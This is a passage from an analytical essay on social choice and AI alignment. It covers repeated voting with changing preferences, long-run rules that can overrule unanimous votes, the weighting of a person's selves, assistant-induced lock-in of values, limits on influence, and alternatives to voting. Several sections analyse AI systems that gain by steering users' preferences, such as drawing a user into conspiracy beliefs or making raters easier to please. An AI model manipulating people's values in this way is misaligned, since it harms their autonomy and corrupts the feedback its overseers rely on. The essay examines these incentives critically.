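This makes large electorates manageable, but not long lists of options. With five options, ten voters of a single type produce about 246 trillion cases. Parkes and Procaccia suggest bundling options into a few lasting categories. Because the possible replies are unlimited, a developer would have to do the same, perhaps by holding votes on three general styles of reply.

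### Electing what people will come round to

Some ordinary voting rules can be justified as electing the option that could become everyone's first choice with the least change to the ballots. *A Dynamic Rationalization of Distance Rationalizability* (Boutilier and Procaccia, 2012) treats these hypothetical changes as actual changes in voters' preferences. In its model, a voter whose favourite did not win either keeps her ranking or moves to the nearest ranking that puts the winner first. The further away that ranking is, the less likely she is to move. The planner's reward in each round is the number of voters whose current favourite is the winner.

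They proved that, with suitable transition probabilities, the best long-run policy is exactly the original voting rule, and this result covers the Borda count. For three options and a discount factor of 0.9, the Borda count is optimal when a voter who ranks the winner second has a 44% chance per round of moving it to first place, and a voter who ranks it third has a 17% chance. On average, the planner loses 2 points of reward while waiting for a voter who ranks the winner second to make that change, and 4 points for one who ranks it third.

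In the earlier example, under the first wording, 40 of the 100 raters rank A over B over C, 35 rank B over C over A, and 25 rank C over B over A. If everyone already agreed with the winner, the total reward would be 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000.

| Option elected every time | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who rank it second | 0 | 65 | 35 |
| Raters who rank it third | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Expected loss while they come round | 240 | 130 | 230 |
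| Long-run reward | 760 | **870** | 770 |

B wins, as it does under the Borda count. Now suppose people get used to style C so quickly that everyone ranks it first after one round. Electing C every time then loses only one point for each of the 75 raters who start with another favourite, so its long-run reward is 925. The planner does better with C than with B, although 75 of the 100 raters prefer B to C at the start.

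Boutilier and Procaccia call their result a proof of concept and acknowledge that it depends on very specific transition probabilities. The result justifies the Borda count only for voters who come to favour whatever wins, and only if they do so at the required rates. Voters who tire of the winner, as users of the warm chatbots partly did in the companionship trial, would need a different rule.

### Whether a long-run rule may overrule everyone

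Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, apply the conditions of social choice theory to the planner's reward function instead of the voting rule. They also replace rankings with utilities, numbers that show how much each person gets from each option. They impose four conditions:

- If everyone gets more from x than from y, then x earns a higher reward.
- The ranking of x and y depends only on people's utilities for x and y.
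- The ranking stays the same if someone adds a constant to all of one person's utilities, or multiplies everyone's utilities by the same positive number.
- Swapping two people's utilities makes no difference.

Their representation theorem, which adapts a classic result about fixed preferences, says that a reward function meets these conditions exactly when it ranks the options in each profile by total utility. If the planner also discounts future rewards in the usual way, the best policy maximises the expected value of

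Σ γᵗ f(total utility at step t),

where f is some increasing function.

The second result needs more than the four conditions, which cover comparisons between options within one profile but not between a round in one profile and a round in another. A planner could add a bonus of 100 whenever the voters agree, whatever they agree on, and still meet all four. With fixed preferences the bonus would make no difference, since every option would receive it or none would. With changing preferences, the planner would have a reason to steer people towards agreement. Kulkarni and Neth treat the two descriptions of the reward function as equivalent, but moving from one to the other requires a further judgement about which profiles are better to be in.

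Kulkarni and Neth disagree with Parkes and Procaccia about unanimity. Parkes and Procaccia think it "self evident" that a group should never choose an option if everyone prefers a particular alternative, and say that MoveOn's members would be outraged if MoveOn did so. Kulkarni and Neth reply that this rule may suit a series of separate votes but not the pursuit of long-run welfare.

Suppose everyone prefers x to y now. For each person, x yields 1 now and nothing later, while y yields nothing now and 1 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, x is worth 1 and y is worth

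0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9.

The long-run rule therefore chooses y against a unanimous vote. It would do so for any discount factor above 0.5.

The states in this model contain only people's preferences, so today's choice can affect later rewards only by changing what people want. Choosing y raises later rewards because it turns the voters into people who get more from what the planner will give them. Despite the resemblance, this differs from ordinary prudence, such as getting vaccinated or saving for retirement, because someone who saves can want the later benefit from the start.

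Kulkarni and Neth are right that unanimity about this round need not settle what is best over many rounds, since the voters may not have thought about the later ones. The planner can check by describing both courses in full and asking the voters again. If everyone still chooses x, the only support the planner can cite for y is the approval of the people y would produce.

Parkes and Procaccia's algorithms can enforce unanimity and plan within that constraint, which in this case loses eight points per person. But a single dissenter removes this protection. A stricter condition would require the planner to elect any option that beats each of the others in a majority vote. With two options and an odd number of voters, that condition would determine every result, leaving the planner no choices.

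### Giving a person's other selves a vote

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) discusses the same conflict within one life. In his example, Aneri can train as a police officer or work in conservation. Police work would make her value conformity more, and it would then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation would suit her present ones. A planner who maximised her satisfaction over time could choose police work for her because of that small difference.

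Pettigrew proposes that someone whose preferences change treat herself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. The collective's utility for an outcome is a weighted average of the selves' utilities. She then combines these utilities with her present beliefs about what is likely to happen. He thinks it reasonable to give more weight to selves who resemble the present one, and some weight to past selves whose sacrifices she now benefits from.

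In another of his cases, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to sign now, but knows he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets once he retires. Suppose his present self rates giving at 8 and portraits at 2, while his retired self rates them at 1 and 9. Fernando should sign only if his present self has more than about 57% of the weight.

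Burri (2022) objects in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* that nothing in the theory of rationality determines how much weight each self should get. In her counterexample, Fernanda wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. Giving more weight to selves closer to the present one favours the portraits, although it seems reasonable to think Fernanda's later values are better. Pettigrew's theory can accommodate this by giving morally better selves more weight, but then the moral judgement determines the choice.

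A developer could use the same method to combine each rater's selves before combining the raters. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, influencing him scored better over a long horizon. If the planner instead gives each version of Bob a fixed weight and lets both judge the whole course of events, the length of the horizon no longer matters. With the numbers used earlier, the system should leave Bob alone if his natural self has more than about 65% of the weight.

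But that calculation gives a vote to a version of Bob, the conspiracy theorist, who will never exist if the system leaves Bob alone. If only the versions of Bob who come to exist can vote, the threshold falls to 45%. The developer has to decide which versions can vote as well as set the weights.

Pettigrew has also used this account to look for a better test of nudges than people's own judgement of them. L. A. Paul and Sunstein had noticed that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. In some cases, a nudge in either direction would fail a test of later approval. Suppose Cheragh is wondering whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise above what the book can meet, and she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay where they are, and she will wish she had.

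### Taking turns

Most research on repeated voting is about how to treat people fairly over many decisions, rather than how to handle preferences that change. In Lackner's model of perpetual voting, a group makes a series of choices, and the rule can take account of who has lost before. If 60% of a group always want one thing and 40% another, majority rule gives the majority all of the next ten decisions, while a proportional rule would give the minority four of them.

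Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh (2023), in *Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting*, sort research on voting over time by what it assumes about how preferences change. Preferences may be static, change for outside reasons (someone wants a meal without meat on Fridays), or adapt to earlier decisions (someone refuses to eat at the same restaurant twice in a row). Much of the work they survey, including that on perpetual voting and public projects, assumes preferences of the first two kinds. Their example of work on the third kind is Parkes and Procaccia.

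Some of these rules have the practical advantage of needing no forecast of what people will want later. But they can give a minority less than its fair share if its preferences adapt. Suppose the 40% live with the majority's choice for a few months and half of them get used to it. A proportional rule applied to the new ballots gives the remaining 20% two decisions in ten and counts the others as satisfied. The minority's share has halved because it lost the earlier votes.

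Recent work that applies social choice to AI alignment often keeps preferences fixed even when it models a long series of decisions. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) combines the preferences of people with different reward functions within one Markov decision process. Because there are infinitely many policies to vote on, the paper expresses each person's preferences through the volume of regions of the policy space, which allows it to apply the Borda count and approval voting. This addresses disagreement between people, but not the possibility that the chosen policy will change their reward functions.

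### Assistants that hold values back

Tomašev and colleagues model change across a whole population. In their model, described earlier, each assistant's estimate M follows its user's values V at rate λ and pulls them back with strength α. The full rule for a user's values is

V(t+1) = V + random exploration + s(N − V) + α(M − V) + w(E − V),

where N is the average of her neighbours' values, s is the strength of social influence, E is the set of values that would serve her best, and w is how fast she learns from experience.

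The lag formula given earlier implies that any pull from the assistant has a downside while E drifts steadily. Tomašev and colleagues link this to Pettigrew's work, because an assistant that learns only from the past gives all the weight to a person's past selves.

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden change in E. A population with weak influence (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while one with strong influence (α = 0.5) stayed far from E but kept using its assistants heavily. They describe the second population as trapped, but it appears from the equations to be recovering very slowly. The figures below use their default values of 0.1 for λ and 0.05 for w, and assume that E stays constant after the change.

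| Strength of the assistant's pull (α) | Steps to close half the gap | Gap remaining after 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 25 | 6% |
| 0.5 | **80** | **37%** |

Tomašev and colleagues' own stability theorem also implies that the effects of a single shock eventually die away. Values in this model can therefore recover, and lock-in means a long delay, or a permanent lag if circumstances keep changing.

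Voting more often doesn't necessarily help. In one extension, institutions move towards the population's average values at rate κ, and E moves with them. If outside forces alone would move E at speed v, its actual speed is

v / (1 + (κ / w)(1 + α / λ)).

When κ equals w, institutions change at half the outside speed if assistants have no influence, at a third of that speed if α is 0.1, and at a seventh if α is 0.5. Raising κ slows them further. Regular votes on how AI should behave would follow public opinion closely, so they would also reflect any delay in it.

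Another extension pulls every assistant towards one central set of values, C, chosen by the developer. Suppose two groups would be best served by values at +1 and −1, C is at 0, and the groups do not influence each other. With α and λ at 0.1 and the pull towards C equally strong, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5. If C came from a vote, the groups would disagree half as much in the next vote, and the developer might take this as evidence that people endorse the result.

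Tomašev and colleagues propose lowering α and raising λ whenever a user's values are far from E. In their simulations, this releases people from outdated values. However, the assistant has to measure the distance between V and E, and they admit that a real system would need a proxy for that distance. They also concede that E may move in a harmful direction, such as toward the erosion of human rights, and that an assistant that holds people to their old values would then protect them.

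### Limits on how far a system may move people

Kanwal and Tran do not need to know where people's values ought to go. Their Constructive Alignment restricts the course that preferences may take, which they call a trajectory. Besides the limits on inner conflict and later rejection described earlier, they propose three requirements:

- The system may shift a person's preferences only so far from where they would have gone under a baseline policy.
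- It may not, on average, increase factual error in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should protect her future options.

The requirement about factual error distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, which no formula based on scores alone could do. Conspiracy content gives Bob false beliefs, while a nudge to exercise need not give Diana any. The developer can therefore rule out the conspiracy content and allow the nudge without deciding which version of either person should count. The requirement wouldn't settle how warm a chatbot should be, because a person can come to want more warmth without believing anything false.

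The limit on influence is weaker than it looks. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline. They cap this distance at every step and its sum over time. Because the measure compares averages, a system equally likely to push someone 30 points in either direction counts as having no influence. They describe the cap at each step as a limit on speed, but it limits how far the person's expected preferences can be from the baseline, so it allows a sudden jump within that distance.

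A cap on how much each person's preferences may change also doesn't protect the result of a vote. If A leads B by 51 to 49, a system can reverse the result by changing two votes, and if those voters were nearly indifferent, their preferences may barely have to change. Kanwal and Tran say that the difficulties grow when many users influence one another, and they leave that case to future research. They also don't specify the baseline or the size of any limit. They note that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide where people's preferences already reflect discrimination or addiction.

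### What the planner would have to know

Boutilier and Procaccia write that realistic transition models may be difficult or impossible to obtain. For each type of voter, the planner needs 90 separate probabilities for three options and 71,400 for five. Estimating them means electing options and watching how people's preferences change, so the planner has to influence people to find out how to do it well. The companionship trial provided such information about a few traits of one chatbot. Parkes and Procaccia reply that even a rough division into types would improve on current practice, and that the planner could refine it over time.

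But rough estimates are risky when the rule can overrule voters. Suppose y brings its later benefits only with probability q, and otherwise yields nothing. Its expected value is then 9q, so the planner chooses it over x whenever the planner estimates that q is above 11%. If the planner estimates 30% and the truth is 5%, the rule overrides a unanimous vote for x, which is worth 1, and selects y, which is worth 0.45.

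Parkes and Procaccia also assume that, once a winner is known, each voter's preferences change independently of other voters' preferences. Their model therefore leaves out persuasion between voters, which Tomašev and colleagues include. If voters do influence one another, a small error about a few of them could spread through the whole forecast.

Better data would not remove the planner's incentive to make voters easy to please. Kulkarni and Neth's third condition says that adding a constant to a person's utilities should not change how the planner ranks options. But a planner who adds up utility over time would still gain from any choice that led people to rate everything higher, as in the case Carroll and colleagues constructed.

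Counting only the gap between the chosen option and the alternative would not avoid this, because it would reward making people feel strongly. Bob's gap is 110 points in his natural state and 200 once he is a conspiracy theorist, so the planner would still have a reason to change him. Counting first choices instead, as Boutilier and Procaccia do, rewards getting people used to whatever they receive.

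The ballots do not determine which of these measures to use. Parkes and Procaccia note that an explicit objective of this kind is new to social choice theory, where the rule normally takes only the profile as input. Someone also has to choose the discount factor, the weights on a person's selves and the limits on influence. Voters could choose them, but they would use their present preferences to do so. These choices can change the outcome. In the example with x and y, raising the discount factor from 0.4 to 0.6 reverses the result.

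It is safer to use the models to forecast how preferences will change than to pick winners. A developer could tell people before they vote how each option is likely to change them, elect the winner under an ordinary rule, and repeat the vote on a fixed schedule. She should not reward the system for the results of later votes. This gives up the long-run gains that Kulkarni and Neth hope for, and the first winner will still have changed some of the people who vote the second time. But the voters will have known about that risk when they chose, and nobody running the process will have benefited from changing their minds.

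## Whether instability counts against voting in particular

A developer who has to forecast and limit the effects of every vote might decide to give up voting. That would help only if the alternatives depend less on stable preferences. Bob, Diana and Alice each deal with an AI system alone, and none of their stories involves a vote, so the objection seems to apply well beyond voting. But a vote also imposes a result on some people because of how others answered, which a private assistant does not do.

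### The case that the problem is general

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace the trouble to four assumptions behind most alignment work:

- People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences.
- Rational agents, including AI systems, should maximise expected utility.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

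Only the last assumption involves a group. If the others fail, a better voting rule won't rescue it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people derive preferences from values and reasons. Someone choosing a flight judges each option by price, comfort and time, then weighs these against one another as far as she can. Her preference appears only after this weighing, and if she can't say how much comfort is worth a given saving, she has no complete ranking. People usually know how to make the trade-offs in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or checking maths homework, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that training on preferences can work there. They expect it to fail for an assistant that helps someone with everything for years.

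Over such a period her preferences will change, which they say can happen in two ways. She may become better informed, as Fred would by learning which box held the diamond. Or her values themselves may change, because she takes up an art form to appreciate it, adopts a new way of life or drifts. In that case, neither her earlier nor her later preferences are better informed.

The developer then faces the problems described earlier, including incentives to influence the person and how to weight her past and future selves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that combining those selves treats a person as a collection of moments and ignores what makes her one person.

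The distinction between learning more and coming to want different things is useful but not sharp. A year of violin practice teaches someone about music and also changes what she enjoys, and she may be unable to say which altered her choices. But all of these difficulties arise even with a single user, which strongly supports the view that the objection is not specific to voting.

### Standards suited to a role

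Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with the standards of its role, and using preferences only as evidence of what those standards require. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants. It helps her understand a hard choice and leaves it to her, lets her values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others. They think RLHF already works partly this way, because developers usually ask raters which reply is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would like for themselves.

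A role provides information that scores lack. Bob and Diana have identical scores, but a personal trainer's job includes pressing a tired client to exercise, while a news service's job doesn't include drawing readers into conspiracy theories. An assistant trained to meet a standard also gains nothing directly by making its user easier to please.

Someone still has to set the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society should do this collectively, which again requires deciding how to ask people. The hate speech experiment by Kern and colleagues showed that format still affects answers when people are asked for judgments instead of preferences. Standards can also change with experience, since people who get used to warm chatbots may come to think that a good assistant is warm.

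Role-based standards therefore reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. The system no longer follows every change in a user's wishes, and people set the standard occasionally and in public, where others can check the process.

### The case that voting is more exposed

*The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986) notes that social choice theory takes preferences as given. Its requirements for a good voting rule therefore apply to whatever profile the rule receives. In the example of 100 raters and two wordings, the Borda count treats every rater equally both times, and it never ranks a response below one that everyone likes less. It still elects B under one wording and A under the other, and the developer could not detect this problem by checking requirements of this kind.

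This is a limitation of voting, but reward learning for a single user has it too. A reward function has the same best policy whether or not a quirk of wording produced the function.

Dai and Fleisig suggest how social choice theory might allow for faulty answers. The theory already has a measure called distortion, which is how much worse the winner could be than the best option, given what the ballots leave out. They would extend it to raters whose answers give some features, such as length, more weight than the raters really attach to them. But this assumes that raters have true preferences which their answers misreport, so it covers biased reports but not preferences that people construct on the spot.

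Close contests are a better reason to think that instability is a particular problem for voting. If a slight shift in one person's preferences reverses her choice, she was nearly indifferent, so by her own standards she loses little. In a group, a slight shift in a few members' preferences can make others lose a lot. Suppose 49 people rate reply A at 90 and reply B at 10, another 49 rate them the other way round, and two people rate A at 51 and B at 49. A wins by 51 votes to 49. If a small change in wording then leads the last two to rate A at 49 and B at 51, B wins by 51 votes to 49. Each of the 49 people who strongly prefer A loses 80 points, although none of them has changed her mind.

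Total satisfaction with the winning reply is 5,002 both times, so a developer who tracked only that total would see no difference. But the losers would see one, and they are owed a reason to accept the result. The usual reason is that more people wanted the other reply, but here the wording determined which reply more people wanted.

Some voting rules switch less sharply. Conitzer and colleagues point to rules that choose probabilities instead of a single winner. If the chatbot gave each reply in proportion to its votes, A's share would fall only from 51% to 49%. This might suit requests for poems, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to explain how to make a poison.

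Voting is also less sensitive to one person's wavering than a private assistant that learns from a single user. One careless answer can directly affect that user's assistant, while independent mistakes by many voters largely cancel out. But a vote is more sensitive to anything that sways a few decisive voters.

### Whether other inputs are steadier

Social choice theory can use inputs other than rankings. Conitzer and colleagues list approvals, grades, judgments about whether a statement is true, and probabilities. In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) describes how economists came to rely on little more than each person's ranking after Lionel Robbins persuaded many of them in the 1930s that comparing one person's gains with another's had no scientific basis. Sen wants them to use more information again, partly by allowing some comparisons between people.

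Utilities contain more information than rankings, but they aren't necessarily more stable. In the experiment with social security numbers, prices moved much more than rankings of similar products, so utilities would have been the less stable input.

Grades can be more stable if the developer takes the median rather than the average. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one evaluator would honestly give a reply 3 out of 10 and two others would give it 6. If the first exaggerates and gives it 0, the average falls from 5 to 4 but the median stays at 6. The median would protect against one careless answer in the same way. But if new instructions lower everyone's grade by two points, the median also falls by two points.

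Principles look more promising, since most returning participants in *PRISM-X* still endorsed their earlier statements about AI. But general principles may be stable partly because they leave hard cases open. Suppose 90 of 100 people approve of honesty in an assistant and 85 approve of kindness. At least 75 must approve of both, and they may do so for decades without deciding whether a beginner's short story should get a blunt reply or a gentle one.

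Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating the principles themselves as voters. Raters would justify their rankings by saying how well each reply satisfies each principle on a fixed list. The AI system would learn to score replies by each principle separately, and then to combine the scores. Fatigue and changes of mind don't affect principles such as honesty and kindness, but people still judge which reply is kinder and how much kindness matters, and the developer writes the list.

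Judgments have a different weakness, which appears even when everyone is consistent. Suppose a chatbot should refuse a request only if the information is both dangerous and hard to find elsewhere.

| Raters | Dangerous? | Hard to find? | Refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 33 | Yes | No | No |
| 33 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes (67)** | **Yes (67)** | **No (66)** |

The group's answers favor refusal if the developer asks about the two reasons, but they favor having the chatbot answer if she asks about the conclusion. A single rater who reasoned consistently could not produce this conflict, but in a group the choice of question can decide the outcome without changing what anybody thinks.

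### An older dispute about democracy

Democratic theorists argued about changing preferences long before AI alignment was a field. In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954), the economist James Buchanan objected to Arrow's treatment of values as given. He argued that if democracy is government by discussion, people's values can change while they are deciding. He also denied that a vote discovers what society wants. Buchanan wrote that voting and the market rest on a philosophy that "presumes no social utility" (quoted in DBx, *Quotation of the Day*, 2017).

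Buchanan was therefore untroubled by cycling majorities. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Interview with James Buchanan*, he said that if people's preferences produce a cycle, a democracy should have that cycle, because power ought to rotate between majorities. Rizzo (2014), in *James M. Buchanan*, develops a related theme from Buchanan's work, that preferences emerge in the course of choosing. On this view, choice matters because it expresses a person's autonomy, not because it satisfies preferences she already had.

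On this view, instability is no objection to a vote, because nobody claimed that the vote found a lasting collective will. A developer could likewise treat each result as provisional. But rotation in power requires that losers can win later, and a system that changes its voters' preferences, as Bob's system did, could keep one majority in power indefinitely.

The political scientist William Riker was much more pessimistic. In the summary given by *Beating the system* (Farrell, 2003), he held that a result depends as much on how someone presents the choices as on what voters prefer. The earlier vote about drug doses shows how this can happen, because before the discussion each option lost to one of the others. If people vote between two of the options, and then between the winner and the third, the third option wins. Whoever sets the order can therefore pick the winner without any voter changing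 her mind.

Riker's problem is therefore separate from unstable preferences, but both give power to the person who asks the questions. List reports that Riker's reading has lost support, partly because cycles seem to be rare in practice. With three options there are six possible rankings, and cycles are most likely when voters are equally likely to hold each one. In a large electorate, if voters are even slightly more likely to hold some rankings than others, a cycle is usually very unlikely.

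Elster traced the problem to a confusion between the market and the forum. Consumers can please themselves when their choices affect only them, but citizens' choices also affect other people, who may fairly object to living under preferences that are spiteful or that adapted to bad options. Elster was sympathetic to the idea that public debate should change preferences before anyone counts them. People in a debate have to appeal to the common good, and they may come to believe what at first they only said. But he warned that people who adjust their convictions to match their speeches have not become more autonomous, and that those who take part in demanding discussions tend to be privileged.

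Rating tasks blur Elster's distinction between consumers and citizens. Someone who sets the tone of her own assistant acts as a consumer, but a rater whose ratings shape everyone's assistant acts as a citizen, even though the form looks like a product review. Dai and Fleisig similarly separate preferences that a developer can personalise from judgments that must apply to every user. Leaving tone to each user would remove many unstable preferences from the vote.

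John Dryzek and Christian List tried to reconcile the two traditions in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003). They argued that discussion can create the conditions for voting to give meaningful results, for example by making preferences more nearly single-peaked. Miller had made a similar argument in *Deliberative democracy and social choice* (1992), and added that a group might use different decision rules for different kinds of issue. On this view, changes of preference are part of the case for voting. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Gordon Tullock expected less from discussion, because they doubted that conflicts of interest generally vanish once voters are fully informed.

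List later proved a limit on what discussion can do. He treated it as a function that turns the group's rankings before the discussion into its rankings afterwards, and set five conditions:

- The function works for any starting rankings.
- Everyone ends with a consistent ranking.
- If everyone starts with the same ranking, they keep it.
- Nobody's final ranking always ignores her starting one.
- The final rankings of any two options depend only on how people first ranked those two.

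With three or more options, the only function that meets all five conditions is the one under which nobody changes her mind. A version of the result also holds for judgments. List thinks the last condition is too strict, since people may reconsider two options after hearing what others think of a third. Without that condition, a group can allow preferences to change, but it has to guard against participants who misstate their views of the third option to shift opinion on the other two.

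### Five ways to decide how an AI should behave

Comparing voting with other methods shows which parts of the objection follow a developer who abandons it.

| Method | Construction | Influence | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant serving one person | Yes | Yes, directly | Yes, but she can change her instructions |
| Bargaining between groups | Yes, over what to accept | Yes, through expectations | Yes, once a deal binds them |
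| Principles chosen behind a veil of ignorance | Partly, through attitudes to risk | Less | Less |
| Deliberating panel | Yes, openly | Yes, through whoever guides it | Yes, by design |
| Constitution written by a company | For its authors | Indirectly | Yes, whenever the company chooses |

An assistant serving one person faces all three problems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show that it can still have an incentive to influence its user even if it uses a different reward function for each task. If it receives 9 points for summarising an article and 4 for checking a contract, it gains by steering its user towards summaries. They propose systems that perform each task as well as possible but have no preference between tasks, though they say it is unclear how to build these at scale.

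**Bargaining** replaces the count with consent, but what people consent to depends on what they expect. Suppose speakers of two languages have to divide 100 hours of engineering work. Without a deal, the groups believe they would get *a* and *b* hours. A standard solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of the two groups' gains. If each hour is worth the same to a group, the first group gets

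(100 + a − b) / 2 hours.

If both expect 20 hours, they split the work equally. If something persuades the first group to expect only 10, its share falls to 45. Someone can still gain by influencing a group's expectations, but a small change in them changes the deal only slightly, whereas two voters switching sides can reverse the result of a close vote. Each group also has to decide who speaks for it, perhaps by voting.

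Behind a **veil of ignorance**, a device associated with John Rawls, people choose principles without knowing their own position. Someone who doesn't know whether she likes warm chatbots can't favour them for that reason, so AI's influence on personal tastes has much less effect on the choice. Attitudes to risk still affect it. Suppose one design gives 90 users a benefit of 10 and the other 10 a benefit of 1, while a second gives all 100 a benefit of 8. Harsanyi, who assumed an equal chance of being anyone and no aversion to risk, would choose the first because its average is 9.1. Rawls would choose the second to protect the worst off. The disease problem showed that wording can reverse people's attitudes to risk, so framing could affect whether they agree with Harsanyi or Rawls.

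Some evidence suggests that such choices last. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues had people choose a principle for an AI assistant. Those who didn't know their position more often prioritized the worst off, and were more likely to stand by their choice once they knew how it would affect them.

Developers could also use principles that people *would* agree on, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour where real negotiation would take too many resources. This avoids relying on answers that people construct for a questionnaire, but whoever imagines the agreement decides what the imaginary parties know and care about.

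Members of **a deliberating panel** are supposed to form and revise their views, so change alone doesn't count against the panel. The objection applies to how their views change, and especially to who writes the briefing and guides the discussion. If the members still disagree and take a vote, the points about close contests apply to that vote.

**A constitution written by a company** requires no vote. In Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and an AI model uses them to compare replies. Conitzer and colleagues note that the method's inventors described their choice of principles as "fairly ad-hoc". Public opinion can shift without altering such a text, but people still have to interpret it. Edelman and colleagues argue that vague principles fail in new situations and leave developers to patch them afterwards. Their example is AI moderators that ban members of minorities for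 reclaiming slurs.

They also want to distinguish values that people reconsider from values that drift under outside pressure. The same distinction applies to companies. A company might relax a rule against flattery because it has learned something about kindness or because flattering products sell, and the new wording could be identical either way. A constitution avoids much of the objection only because it doesn't claim to report what the public wants. If the company asks the public to help write it, the company again faces the problems of elicitation.

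### The part that belongs to voting

Construction, influence and revision of preferences are also problems for alternatives to voting. A private assistant's behaviour is justified by its user's answers, but it mainly affects that user. A company's constitution binds millions of people, but the company doesn't have to justify it by their answers. A vote binds people, and its result is justified by other people's answers. The part of the objection specific to voting is that the losers can reject this justification if the answers came from the wording or order of the questions, or from the influence of the system that won the last vote.

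This complaint is strongest when the vote is close and the losers care a great deal. Requiring a larger majority only partly helps. If 60 of 100 people must agree before the developer changes how a chatbot behaves, two unsteady voters can no longer reverse a result of 51 to 49, but they can still decide the outcome when support stands at 59. The rule also favours the chatbot's existing behaviour, which the developer may have chosen without asking anyone.
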